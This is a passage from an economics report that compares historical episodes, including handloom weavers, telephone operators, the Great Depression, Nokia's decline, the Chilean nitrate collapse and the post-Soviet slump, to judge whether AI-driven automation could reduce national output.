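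If the example economy went through such a pause, output would rise from 1,000 to 1,370 while wages stayed at 600, and the labor share would fall from 60 to 44 percent. Britain's labor share may have fallen much less. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argues that it hardly changed. The difference comes from prices. Suppose money wages and the prices of the food and housing that workers buy both rise 10 percent, while the average price of what the country produces falls 10 percent. Workers can buy no more than before, but their wages are worth 22 percent more in terms of what the country produces (1.1 / 0.9). Workers' buying power can therefore stagnate without any shift of income to owners.

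Historians also disagree about the wage figures. Gregory Clark's *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (2005) found faster growth in real wages than Allen did, largely because Clark measured the cost of living differently.

British output still grew strongly over the decades in which power looms spread, though it fell in some years after poor harvests or financial crises. Allen's explanation for the pause also helps to explain this growth. New technology raised the return on capital, and owners invested much of their extra profit in more capital. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, owners also save most of what they gain, but weak demand discourages firms from investing.

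### Telephone operators

Before dial telephones, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, study the effects of AT&T, which ran most of the network, replacing operators with mechanical switches. AT&T employed just over 1 percent of US nonfarm workers, and about half of its staff were operators, so its operators made up roughly 0.5 percent of nonfarm employment.

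AT&T's switch to dial service was abrupt in each city but slow across the country. Once the equipment was in place, the company could switch a local exchange in minutes, and the number of young women working as operators in that city fell by 50 to 80 percent. But only 32 percent of the company's telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last exchanges switched in 1978. The technology dated from the 1880s, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021).

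Many women changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this by matching census records to family trees on a genealogy website. They compared telephone operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that did not, and with similar working women from the same neighborhoods. Ten years later, operators from the cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women who still worked, those from the cities that switched were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less.

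Women who came of age after the switch did better. Feigenbaum and Gross studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T hired most of its operators. The share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job was effectively unchanged, rising by 0.03 points. More of them became secretaries or restaurant workers, and their wages did not clearly fall. But the margin of error on the change in employment is about 0.8 points, so the result does not quite rule out that employment fell by one job for every operator job lost. Meng and Chen found the same limitation in studies of AI.

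Other jobs replaced the lost ones less well in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate the effect on national output, but the effect was probably too small to notice. If operators had earned the average wage, their combined pay would have been about 0.3 percent of GDP, and AT&T took decades to replace them. The new switches did little to raise output elsewhere. After a city changed to dial service, AT&T usually raised its charges, and a business saved less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

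### Farm productivity and the Great Depression

In 1920, about 30 percent of Americans lived on farms. Between 1929 and 1932, farm income fell by more than half and US real GDP fell by about 26 percent.

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Bruce Greenwald, with three co-authors, argue in *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati and colleagues, 2012) that farming was the underlying cause of the Depression. In their account, the original shock was an improvement, because farmers learned to produce more with less labor. Whether this helps or harms the economy depends on whether farmers can leave for other work.

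Suppose output per farmer rises by 10 percent, and demand for food is inelastic, with an elasticity of 0.5. If farmers can move freely to city jobs, the price of food falls by about 9 percent, people buy about 5 percent more of it, and about 5 percent of farmers leave. The rest earn as much as before, since their pay has to stay in line with what they could earn in a city. The economy gains the extra food and whatever the former farmers now produce.

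If nobody can leave farming, farmers have to sell the extra 10 percent of food. The price must fall by 17 percent to sell it all, so each farmer's income falls by 9 percent. People in cities save on food what farmers lose, so total spending falls only if farmers cut back by more than city people increase their purchases.

Delli Gatti and colleagues think farmers had to cut their spending at once because they were poorer and could not borrow, while city households could wait to see whether food would stay cheap. In their account, factories that sold to farmers then laid off workers, which left farmers with even fewer jobs to move to. DeLong (2025) considers the argument coherent but does not fully accept it.

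#### Farm income collapsed, but farm output did not

Cheng, Crucini and Kim (2026), in *Which U.S. States Suffered a Greater Great Depression and Why?*, separate prices from quantities for each state. Using farm prices, they find that the quantity of farm output rose in 1931. Adjusting farm income with the consumer price index instead gives a 56 percent fall between 1929 and 1932, which looks like a collapse in production. Serious losses of output came later, with the droughts and dust storms that began in 1933.

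Farming seems to account for about 7 percentage points of the fall in national output during the Depression when the figures are adjusted for consumer prices, but very little when they are adjusted for farm prices. Services account for about 14 points, and manufacturing for about a third of the total fall. Income per person, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 48 percent in South Dakota and 15 percent in Maryland, but much of that gap reflects what farm products could buy rather than how much farmers grew.

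Delli Gatti and colleagues accept that farm output did not fall, but they argue that lost farm income reduced output in the cities, so the size of the income loss matters. They put it at 13 percent of GDP. But that figure includes money that farmers paid other producers for supplies, and they divide the loss by the much smaller GDP of 1932. Farmers' net income fell by $4.4 billion, or about 4 percent of 1929 GDP.

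If farmers cut their spending by 90 cents for each dollar they lost and city people spent 40 cents of each dollar they saved, total spending would at first have fallen by $2.2 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. Adding later rounds of spending cuts, as in the example economy, would have brought the fall to about 7 percent. The true figure could be higher, because net income leaves out farm workers' wages, which also fell.

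Other estimates are larger. *Not guilty?* (Federico 2005) reports that the economist Jakob Madsen studied 15 countries and attributed about half of the fall in consumption to the fall in farm prices relative to other prices. Even if that is right, it does not show that productivity made farm prices fall.

#### Did productivity cause the fall in prices?

*The Shaky Foundation of Farm Policy in the United States* (Zobbe and Paarlberg, 2003) collects the official figures from the time, indexed so that the 1909–1914 average equals 100.

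| Year | Farm prices | Farm prices relative to what farmers bought | Farm productivity | Gross farm income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 211 | 105 | 103 | 210 |
| 1921 | 125 | 82 | 97 | 137 |
| 1925 | 156 | 99 | 101 | 180 |
| 1929 | 146 | 95 | 103 | 183 |
| 1930 | 126 | 87 | 103 | 151 |
| 1931 | 87 | 70 | 113 | 110 |
| 1932 | 65 | 61 | 113 | 84 |

Farm productivity was the same in 1930 as in 1920. It rose 10 percent in 1931, but farm prices had already fallen 14 percent in a year by then, and such a sudden rise looks more like a good harvest than the gradual spread of machinery. Even if farmers had sold 10 percent more, an elasticity of demand of 0.5 would explain only a 17 percent fall in price, and prices fell 55 percent between 1929 and 1932.

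Mechanization was also far from complete. Census takers counted about 250,000 tractors on American farms in 1920, 920,000 in 1930 and 1.6 million in 1940, but even in 1940 fewer than one farm in four had a tractor.

Federico finds no general glut of farm products in the 1920s. By most measures, US farm prices had returned to their prewar level relative to other prices by the end of the decade. Between 1929 and 1937, total factor productivity grew more slowly in farming than in any other major part of the US economy.

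Farmers' real income fell 55 percent between 1917 and 1921, mainly because European demand dropped after the First World War. Their income fell about as much between 1929 and 1932. In the earlier period, the economy went through a sharp recession but recovered within a few years, so a collapse in farm income was not enough to cause a decade of depression.

Federico explains the fall in farm prices more simply, as a result of the Depression. When demand fell, manufacturers kept prices relatively stable and cut production. Farmers had little control over prices and few other ways to earn a living, so they kept producing and accepted lower prices.

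#### Money, banks and blocked migration

Most economists put more weight on money and banks. *A Multisectoral Approach to the U.S. Great Depression* (2009) describes the long-standing view that the Depression resulted from deflationary monetary policy combined with wages that were slow to adjust. Prices fell faster than pay, so workers became more expensive relative to what they produced, and firms laid them off. Bank failures helped shrink the US money supply by about a third between 1929 and 1933. Countries could expand their money supply once they left the gold standard, and Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs showed in 1985 that those that left early generally recovered sooner, a pattern that farm productivity cannot easily explain.

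Farming may still have made the banking crisis worse. About two-thirds of the banks that failed between 1930 and 1932 were in places with fewer than 2,500 people, and many of their customers were farmers who had borrowed heavily to buy land around 1920. But commercial banks had lent farmers only about $3.6 billion, compared with the banking system's $62 billion in assets. Federico concludes that farm loans probably did not set off the panic of 1930. The debts also came mostly from a land boom, not from new machinery.

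Delli Gatti and colleagues have stronger evidence for their claim that farmers could not leave. The share of Americans living on farms fell by 5 percentage points between 1920 and 1929 but by only 1.4 points over the 1930s. About 630,000 people a year moved from farms to cities in the 1920s, when cities had jobs, but only 61,000 did in 1931. The timing suggests that the Depression first blocked migration, even if blocked migration then contributed to the Depression.

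Their account of the recovery fits this too. The Second World War greatly increased demand and moved farm workers into the armed forces and factories. By 1960, about 9 percent of Americans lived on farms, down from 23 percent in 1940. Machines spread faster than in the 1920s, yet national output grew strongly because people who left farming could find other work.

Falling farm incomes therefore probably deepened the Depression, and the lack of city jobs kept farmers poor. There is only weak evidence that rising productivity started the Depression.

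### What happens after productivity improves

Economists have also looked for patterns across decades of data, because they cannot separate the effect of technology from everything else that happened in a single episode. Jordi Galí's *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999) assumes that only technology can permanently change output per hour, and uses this to identify unexpected improvements in technology in US data from 1948 to 1994. After an improvement, hours worked fell for a time. Output rose, but more gradually than productivity.

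Prices that adjust slowly can explain this. Suppose productivity in the example economy rises by 5 percent, but firms do not cut their prices at first and customers still spend 1,000. Customers then buy the same output as before, which firms can produce with 4.8 percent fewer hours of work. Output rises later, once lower prices or lower interest rates lead people to buy more.

Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball used a different method in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006). They measured technology by taking productivity in each industry and removing changes that came from working people and machines harder, from economies of scale, and from shifts between industries. When technology improved, hours and business investment fell sharply in the short run, while output changed little. After a few years, hours and investment recovered and output rose strongly. These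 results fit models in which prices adjust slowly, and in some of those models output can fall for a while.

Economists still dispute whether hours fell. In *What Happens After a Technology Shock?* (2003), Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson applied Galí's method to the level of hours per person instead of its growth rate and found that hours rose. Fernald replied in 2007 that slow changes in the productivity trend had produced that result, and that hours fell once the estimates allowed for those changes. V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan (2008) tested the method on artificial data from a model in which technology raises hours and found that it could wrongly show a fall.

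In *Read All About It!!* (2011), Michelle Alexopoulos measured technological change by counting new books about technology, which avoided the problem of inferring it from productivity. She found that employment rose after the number of new titles increased.

Central bank policy may explain some of the variation. A 2003 study by Galí, David López-Salido and Javier Vallés found that the US economy responded differently to technology shocks before and after 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed how it set policy.

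These studies cover improvements of every kind, including ones that make workers more productive without replacing them. Research on industrial robots is more specific to automation. *Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, with no significant fall in total employment. But *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, found that in the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. Neither study found that robots lowered national output, but both compare industries or regions, a method poorly suited to detecting a fall in demand across the whole country.

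*The Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), by Drago Bergholt, Francesco Furlanetto and Nicolò Maffei-Faccioli, covers the whole US economy and attributes most of the long-run fall in the labor share to automation. It identifies automation shocks partly by the pattern of effects a model predicts, so it is not an independent test of whether automation can reduce output.

### How far the past applies to AI

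This evidence contains no clear case of automation alone lowering a country's real output. The closest is Basu, Fernald and Kimball's finding that output barely grows at first while hours worked and investment fall. Such a delay in growth could worsen a recession that had already begun.

Past automation also happened much more slowly than AI automation does in the most alarming forecasts. The figures below are approximate, and the farm figures include people who left farming by choice.

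| Episode | Share affected at the start | Pace of decline | National output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton handlooms in Britain, 1830–1850 | 3–4 percent of workers | 0.1 percent of workers a year | Grew |
| US telephone operators, 1920–1940 | 0.5 percent of nonfarm workers | 0.01 percent of workers a year | Effect too small to see |
| US farming, 1920–1940 | 30 percent of the population | 0.3 percentage points a year | Fell after 1929, mainly for other reasons |
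| US farming, 1940–1960 | 23 percent of the population | 0.7 percentage points a year | Grew |
| Citrini's AI scenario, 2026–2028 | Most office workers | 3 percent of workers a year | Falls |

Even the rapid move out of farming after 1940 was only about a quarter as fast as the job losses in Citrini's scenario. A slower shock gives employers time to create other jobs, and central banks can offset the lost spending with modest interest rate cuts. A shock several times as fast might overwhelm both employers and central banks, but no past episode shows whether it would.

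AI could also affect more occupations at once. Young women who might have become operators found work as secretaries, a job the new switches could not do. AI can do much of the work in both jobs. If it spreads through most office jobs at the same time, displaced workers would have to move into very different occupations, as farmers did. Farmers moved in large numbers only when cities were short of workers.

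Governments are better prepared in some ways than they were in 1929. Deposit insurance makes bank runs less likely, unemployment benefits replace some lost spending, and the Federal Reserve can expand the money supply without being constrained by a gold standard. These protections would help against a shortage of demand, but they would not by themselves give displaced workers, such as accountants, the skills for new jobs.

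## When the collapse of an industry lowered national output

No past wave of automation clearly lowered a country's real output, but the collapse of a major industry or export market has come closer to doing so. In Finland, Chile and the former Soviet Union, output fell by between 8 percent and more than a third during such a collapse. Each suffered other shocks at the same time, such as a world recession or a banking crisis, so the collapse explains only part of the fall.

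### Nokia and Finland

Finland's real GDP fell by 7.8 percent in 2009, according to an early estimate in Statistics Finland's *Gross domestic product fell by a record of 7.8 per cent*. There had been no comparable fall since 1918. Suni and Vihriälä (2016), in *Finland and Its Northern Peers in the Great Recession*, use a revised figure of 8.5 percent and note that Sweden, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain lost 5 percent or less. Maliranta, Mankinen and colleagues found in *Suhdanne- ja rakennekriisi yhtä aikaa* (2011) that the electronics industry, which the phone maker Nokia dominated, accounted for close to 2 percentage points of Finland's fall.

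Estimates of Nokia's share of the fall range from about an eighth to almost a third. *Nokia and Finland in a Sea of Change* (Ali-Yrkkö, 2010) puts Nokia's contribution at 0.99 points. This counts only the value added of Nokia's Finnish operations, which dropped from 2.6 percent of GDP in 2008 to 1.6 percent in 2009, and leaves out any effect on other firms. Global Times' *Nokia's decline hits Finnish economy* (2013) attributes nearly a third of the fall to Nokia, or about 2.7 points. The whole electronics industry directly contributed less than that, so the figure can be right only if it includes large indirect losses. Such losses seem unlikely, because most of the lost income was profit that belonged to people outside Finland, who would have spent little of it there. Suni and Vihriälä estimate that Nokia directly accounted for a third of a different decline, the fall in Finnish GDP between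 2008 and 2014.

Finland's output fell in 2009 mainly because world trade collapsed, not because of new technology. Export volumes fell by 24 percent that year, while household consumption fell by only 2.1 percent, according to Statistics Finland's *Bruttonationalprodukten minskade med 7,8 procent i fjol* (2010). The collapse in trade also hurt makers of machinery and paper. Phones running Google's Android software took most of Nokia's smartphone customers over the next few years, and in 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

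#### Who lost the income

Foreigners owned 80 to 90 percent of Nokia's shares, so Maliranta and colleagues conclude that most of the loss fell outside Finland. Suppose Nokia's Finnish profits drop by 100 and foreigners own 85 percent of the shares. At the 26 percent corporate tax rate of the time, the Finnish government loses 26. Foreign shareholders lose 63 of the remaining 74, and Finnish shareholders lose 11. GDP falls by 100, but Finnish residents, including the government, lose only 37.

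The official GNI figures probably show a smaller gap, because the profits Nokia kept instead of paying out as dividends counted as Finnish income. For the same reason, Maliranta and colleagues think the national accounts overstated what Finland gained from Nokia in the early 2000s.

The loss of tax revenue from Nokia hurt Finland. Nokia paid 23 percent of the country's corporate tax in 2003, 9 percent in 2008 and an estimated 2.5 percent in 2009. In Salo, where Nokia had a phone factory, the company paid about 90 percent of the town's corporate tax in 2008, which was almost a fifth of the town budget.

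By 2012, Nokia's value added in Finland was negative. *Microsoft Acquires Nokia* (Ali-Yrkkö, Kalm and colleagues, 2013) defines value added as the sum of a firm's labor costs, depreciation, rents and operating profit in the country. If the first three total 100 and the firm records an operating loss of 120, its value added is −20. Nokia recorded much of its worldwide profit and loss in Finland, so Finnish GDP rose and fell with sales of phones assembled in other countries. GDP could swing in the same way in a country where an AI company records its worldwide profits.

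#### How far software filled the gap

Nokia employed about 1 percent of Finnish workers at its peak and less than half that share by mid-2013, but Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues find that hiring in software and IT services largely made up for the jobs lost at equipment makers. Maliranta and Ylä-Anttila (2010) report in *Kasvustrategia kateissa* that Finland's IT service exports were already twice its mobile phone exports in 2009. Some of that change happened inside existing firms, which moved manufacturing abroad and kept design work in Finland.

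There is much less evidence that software replaced the lost output. In 2014, Finnish GDP was still 6 to 7 percent below its 2008 level, and information and communication technology as a whole, including software, accounted for more than 60 percent of the decline. Nokia's Finnish operations had recorded far more value added per worker than most firms, so replacing each lost job with a software job would not have restored GDP. *The slowdown in Finnish productivity growth* (Jurvanen, Calligaris and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the lasting drop in demand from the electronics industry may have held back productivity across the economy.

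Finland's weak recovery had other causes besides Nokia's decline. Readers moved from newspapers to the internet, which reduced demand for Finnish paper. Finnish labor had also become expensive relative to its competitors', and because Finland uses the euro, it could not make its exports cheaper by letting its currency fall. Suni and Vihriälä simulate a wage freeze from 2009 and find that it would have raised GDP by only about 1 percent by 2015.

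It is also unclear when Finland began to underperform. In their paper *2013*, Anttonen, Kuusi and colleagues (2019) compare Finland with an average of other countries, weighted to match its growth before the crisis. Finnish growth followed that average closely until 2013, then fell behind. This suggests that the 2009 fall was mostly the effect of a world recession on an exporting country, and that Finland's own problems mattered more later.

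### Chile and synthetic nitrogen

Chile lost the market for its main export to a foreign invention. Nitrate from the Atacama Desert, used as fertilizer and to make explosives, provided more than three-quarters of Chile's exports and over half of its government revenue at its peak. German chemists then learned to make nitrogen compounds from air. *From Boom to Bust* (Rodríguez-Morales, 2026) reports that a German synthetic nitrate came onto the market in 1928 and that the natural industry collapsed in 1931. Prices fell by more than 90 percent, and over 200 nitrate works closed.

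Chile's real GDP fell by a third between 1929 and 1932, and its exports fell from $279 million to $35 million, according to *Great Depression in Chile*, an encyclopedia article. The League of Nations judged that no country had suffered more from the Depression.

Competition from synthetic nitrogen began long before this collapse, but for a long time it reduced Chile's market share without reducing its output. Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the world's nitrogen in the 1890s but only a little over half in 1913, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* dates the end of the industry's expansion to a crisis in 1919–1922, when Chile lost the German market for good. Yet Chile still exported about as much nitrate in 1929 as in 1913, because world demand for fertilizer had grown.

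Sales of copper, Chile's other major export, collapsed in the same years even though no invention had replaced it, so the Depression must have caused a large part of the fall in GDP. Chile's government, which had borrowed heavily abroad, also stopped paying its foreign debts in 1931 and could not borrow to support spending.

Synthetic nitrogen mattered more after the collapse, because without it nitrate prices and tax revenue might have recovered with the world economy. Rodríguez-Morales treats the industry's collapse as effectively irreversible, but *Fertilizer for Victory* finds that the industry had emerged from bankruptcy and recovered by the Second World War. *The Demographic Consequences of the End of Chile's Nitrate Boom, c.1907–1940* finds that population loss in the nitrate districts was limited.

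After the collapse, manufacturing grew strongly in Santiago and Valparaíso, where nitrate companies had their offices and banks. Rodríguez-Morales compares these provinces with a weighted average of other provinces and finds that the value of their industrial production and assets was more than twice what it would have been without the collapse. Managers and money could move from nitrate into textiles or chemicals, but miners and mining equipment could not, and the northern provinces saw no such growth.

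The comparison probably overstates the effect of the nitrate collapse. Chile could no longer afford many imports, so local factories gained customers from foreign firms, and the two largest cities were best placed to supply them.

### Finland's depression of the 1990s

Finland had been through a deeper slump before Nokia's decline. Real GDP fell by 12.1 percent between the third quarter of 1989 and the second quarter of 1993, and did not fully recover until the end of 1996. In December 1990, with the slump already under way, the Soviet Union withdrew from an agreement under which it traded oil for Finnish ships, machinery and paper.

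Gulan, Haavio and Kilponen (2019) use statistical methods in *Can large trade shocks cause crises* to separate the lost trade from the other causes. VoxEU's *Large trade shocks and economic crises* summarizes their later results. Exports to the Soviet Union fell from 2.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP within months. This loss of 1.6 percent of GDP eventually reduced output by 4.7 to 5.9 percent. By 1993 GDP was 17.4 percent below its earlier trend, so the lost trade accounts for 27 to 34 percent of the shortfall.

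Each lost dollar of exports therefore reduced output by about three dollars. One reason is that Finnish firms had to use at least 80 percent domestic inputs in goods for the Soviet Union, so most of the lost orders hit other Finnish producers. Another is that the loss made credit harder to get. The multiplier in the example economy is similar (1 / 0.3 = 3.3), but this is partly a coincidence because the example has no taxes or credit squeeze.

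Domestic causes unrelated to Soviet trade account for about 43 percent of the shortfall in the main estimate. *Can large trade shocks cause crises*, a blog post by Gulan for the Bank of Finland, gives a range of 30 to 48 percent. Finland deregulated its financial system in the 1980s. Borrowing and property prices soared, and the stock market crashed in the spring of 1989. Many firms went bankrupt, and loan losses pushed the banks into crisis.

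Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Enrique Mendoza and Linda Tesar argued in a 2012 paper that the collapse of trade with the Soviet Union was the main cause of Finland's depression. Factories that made goods to Soviet specifications could not easily sell them elsewhere, and Finland lost energy it had bought on favorable terms. But output peaked more than a year before the trade agreement ended, which counts against trade as the main cause. Finnish exports to Russia also dropped sharply in 1998 and 2014 without causing a depression.

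The two causes cannot be completely separated, because the banks' existing troubles made the loss of trade more damaging. In the 2009 recession, by contrast, Finland had no banking problems, and Maliranta and Ylä-Anttila found that employment fell much less relative to output than in the 1990s. Employers kept their staff because they expected orders to return.

Exchange rates help explain the recoveries. Early in the 1990s slump, Finland defended its currency, which kept interest rates high. The currency then lost about 30 percent of its value, and export volumes grew by some 60 percent over six years. By 2009 Finland was using the euro, and its exports stagnated in the years that followed.

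### The post-Soviet collapse

The former Soviet countries lost far more output. In ten of the fifteen, official GDP in 1996 was less than half its 1989 level. Official figures missed a lot of unreported work, but one estimate that allows for it still puts the region's decline at 35 percent between 1989 and 1994. Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, call this a puzzle, because central planning had been so wasteful that abolishing it should have raised output.

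They attribute the fall in output to the end of planning, which broke the links between firms and their suppliers. Many factories had a single source for an essential part, and planners had forced that source to deliver. After planning ended, each firm had to bargain with its suppliers, and the courts were too weak to enforce contracts.

Suppose a finished product worth 100 depends on a chain of four bargains. Each firm must do its work before it can bargain with the next. By then its costs are already sunk and a half-finished part has no other buyer, so it gets only half of what the next firm expects to earn. With n bargains, the amount left for the start of the chain is

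100 × (1/2)ⁿ,

or 6.25 when n is 4. If the supplier of the raw material can get 7 for it elsewhere, the supplier leaves the chain, and output falls from 100 to 7. Everyone could be better off if the firms signed a binding contract in advance.

In another of Blanchard and Kremer's models, a manufacturer needs four inputs and does not know what each supplier could earn elsewhere. It offers them all the same price, and production stops if one refuses. When suppliers' outside opportunities range from nothing to the value of their input to the manufacturer, total output falls by about a quarter, even though no supplier's input is worth more elsewhere.

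#### How much broken links explain

If this theory is right, output should have fallen most for complex goods, meaning those that need many different inputs. Blanchard and Kremer test this with 159 goods in nine countries, seven of them former Soviet republics. Output fell by an average of 46 percent over two or three years, and an increase of one standard deviation in complexity was associated with an extra fall of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. *Extending the economics of disorganization* finds the same pattern in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. These results support the theory as an explanation of why some industries did worse than others, but most of the average decline could still have had another cause.

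Surveys of Russian firms show how the problem changed.

| Share of Russian industrial firms reporting that production was limited by | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortages of materials | 82% | 46% | 23% |
| Insufficient demand | 4% | 51% | 41% |
| Shortages of money | 18% | 45% | 62% |

Shortages of materials were firms' main problem in 1991, when the government still controlled most prices. By 1993 more firms lacked customers or money. Shortages eased within months of price reform in Poland, but in Kyrgyzstan more than half of food processors still named materials as their main problem in 1993.

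The decline also began before the Soviet Union broke up. Shleifer and Vishny (1991) attribute its early stage to the state holding prices too low while enforcing the plan less strictly. Farmers, for example, refused to sell meat at official prices once nobody could make them. Dolinskaya (2002), in *Explaining Russia's Output Collapse*, finds that Russia used less labor and capital and also became less productive, though productivity fell less than earlier research had suggested. Broken supply links probably made the collapse much worse, especially outside Central Europe, but lost demand, scarce credit and the breakdown of the state also contributed.

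Automation does not normally break supply links, because the work still gets done. A link could break if AI took most of a supplier's business and the supplier closed, leaving nobody to do the work that AI could not. In a market economy, though, other suppliers can usually step in.

### Severe losses that stayed local

Cheap imports from China destroyed many American factory jobs after 1990. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared local labor markets whose industries faced different levels of Chinese competition. The more exposed areas lost more manufacturing jobs, had higher unemployment and drew more government benefits. The paper attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to these imports. A later study by the same three economists, with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, estimated that Chinese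 competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

That was less than 2 percent of US employment, spread over 12 years, and real GDP grew by almost a fifth between 2000 and 2007. GDP might still have grown faster without the imports. Comparisons between regions cannot show whether it would have, because they leave out benefits that the whole country shared, such as lower prices. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro included those benefits in a 2019 model and found an overall gain for the United States of about 0.2 percent, despite large local losses.

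Steel shows the same contrast in a case where the cheaper technology was domestic. In September 1977 a steel company announced it would close most of its Campbell Works near Youngstown, Ohio, eliminating about 5,000 jobs. Other mills in the area soon followed, and Youngstown's population has fallen by more than half since 1970. Yet US real GDP grew strongly in 1977 and 1978.

Steel employment fell partly because of imports and partly because of the minimill, a smaller type of plant that melts scrap in electric furnaces. Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker found in *Reallocation and Technology* (2015) that the American steel industry shed about three-quarters of its workers between 1962 and 2005 but produced about as much steel in 2005 as in 1962. Former steelworkers in Youngstown lost a great deal, but the country kept its steel output and freed the labor of some 400,000 workers for other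 uses.

### How credit spread the US housing bust

Housing construction made up between 6 and 7 percent of US GDP at its peak around 2005, enough for its collapse to hurt the national economy. Homebuilding began to fall in 2006 and subtracted about one percentage point from growth in 2007, but at first other spending rose enough to keep GDP growing. Real GDP then fell by about 4 percent between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009, and unemployment reached 10 percent.

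Credit turned a construction slump into a national one in two ways. Households had borrowed heavily against their homes, and many cut their spending when house prices fell. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi (2014) found that counties where households lost more housing wealth also lost more jobs in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants and shops. Banks and other investors had also bought securities backed by mortgages, and their losses made them reluctant to lend to anyone. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich (2014) compared firms that had borrowed from healthier banks with firms that had borrowed from weaker ones. He found that the withdrawal of credit explained between a third and a half of the jobs lost at the small and medium-sized firms in his sample in the year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

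The Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate almost to zero by December 2008 and could not cut it much further. An AI investment bust would be most likely to resemble this episode if lenders had financed data centers with borrowed money and did not know which of them would bear the losses. The fall in technology shares in 2000–2002 did less damage, partly because shareholders bore much of the loss and had mostly not borrowed to buy their shares.

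### Adopting a technology and losing to it

The rule from the accounting example (cost saving minus idle labor) explains why Chile was worse off than a country that automates its own industries. When foreign rivals take a country's export customers, the rivals or those customers get the saving, and the exporting country has only the idle labor.

Suppose an industry pays 100 in wages to provide a service that AI can provide for 20, using resources that could be used elsewhere. If the customers are foreign, assume the home industry loses them all.

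| Who uses the AI | Where the customers are | Change in GDP if all workers stay idle | If half find equal jobs | If all find equal jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home firms | At home | −20 | +30 | +80 |
| Foreign firms | At home | −20 | +30 | +80 |
| Foreign firms | Abroad | −100 | −50 | 0 |

Americans who bought Chinese goods were in the second position, although they saved much less per item than in this example. Chile was close to the third, because foreign farmers bought nearly all of its nitrate and got the benefit of lower prices.

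The outcome in the second position depends on what the foreign AI company charges. If it has few competitors and charges 80 instead of 20, buyers save 20, and GDP falls by 30 when half of the workers find equal jobs.

An exporting country can still lose income when its own firms adopt the technology. Suppose they use AI to keep exporting 100 units of the service, but competition cuts the price from 1 to 0.2. If the AI runs on spare capacity, real GDP does not fall, because the country produces as much as before. But its exports now buy only a fifth as many imports, so its residents are poorer. The Philippines, where call centers and other outsourced office work earn revenue equal to roughly 8 percent of GDP, is more exposed to this risk than the United States.

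### When a sectoral loss becomes a national one

An industry's size limits how much its collapse can directly reduce national output. The loss of 1 percent of GDP from Nokia could not by itself cause an 8 percent fall, nor could the loss of Soviet orders worth 1.6 percent of GDP cause a 12 percent fall. Chile's nitrate industry was large enough for its collapse to do most of the damage directly, since it supplied the country's foreign currency and its government's revenue.

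The collapse of a smaller industry brought down national output only when something else failed too. In Finland in the 1990s and the United States in 2008, credit failed. In Finland in 2009, demand for nearly all exports collapsed, which shows that output can fall without a banking crisis at home. Policy also mattered. Finland's exports revived in the 1990s only after its currency fell. Chile could not borrow, and the Federal Reserve had little room left to cut interest rates.

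The figures below combine annual and quarterly data, and the last column gives the explanation that the evidence best supports.

| Case | Size of the industry or market | Real national output, peak to trough | Who lost income | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2008–2009 | Nokia: 2.6% of GDP | −8.5% | Foreign shareholders, the Finnish government, other exporters | World recession, with Nokia adding about 1 point |
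| Chile, 1929–1932 | Nitrate: over three-quarters of exports at its peak | −33% | Miners, the government, mine owners | The Depression, on top of competition from synthetic nitrogen |
| Finland, 1989–1993 | Soviet exports: 2.4% of GDP | −12% | Workers, borrowers, bank owners | Credit bust and other domestic causes first, lost Soviet trade second |
| Former Soviet Union, 1989–1994 | Most of the economy | About −35%, including unreported work | Most households | End of central planning, with broken supply links and lost demand |
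| US regions exposed to China, 1999–2011 | Jobs lost: under 2% of employment | No national fall from this cause | Factory workers and their towns | Import competition |
| US steel, 1962–2005 | About 1% of jobs at the start | No national fall from this cause | Steelworkers and their towns | Minimills and imports |
| US housing, 2006–2009 | Homebuilding: 6–7% of GDP | −4% | Indebted homeowners, builders, bank shareholders | Household debt and the failure of credit |

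## What current forecasts include and leave out

No past episode shows how a shock as fast as those in the most alarming AI scenarios would affect output, so forecasters rely on models and judgment. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds forecasts that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Some of this range reflects different expectations of AI, some comes from different economic assumptions, and the rest disappears once the forecasts use the same units.

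### From tasks to productivity

Many forecasts start from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) in the whole economy rises by roughly

the activity's cost as a share of GDP × the percentage fall in that cost.

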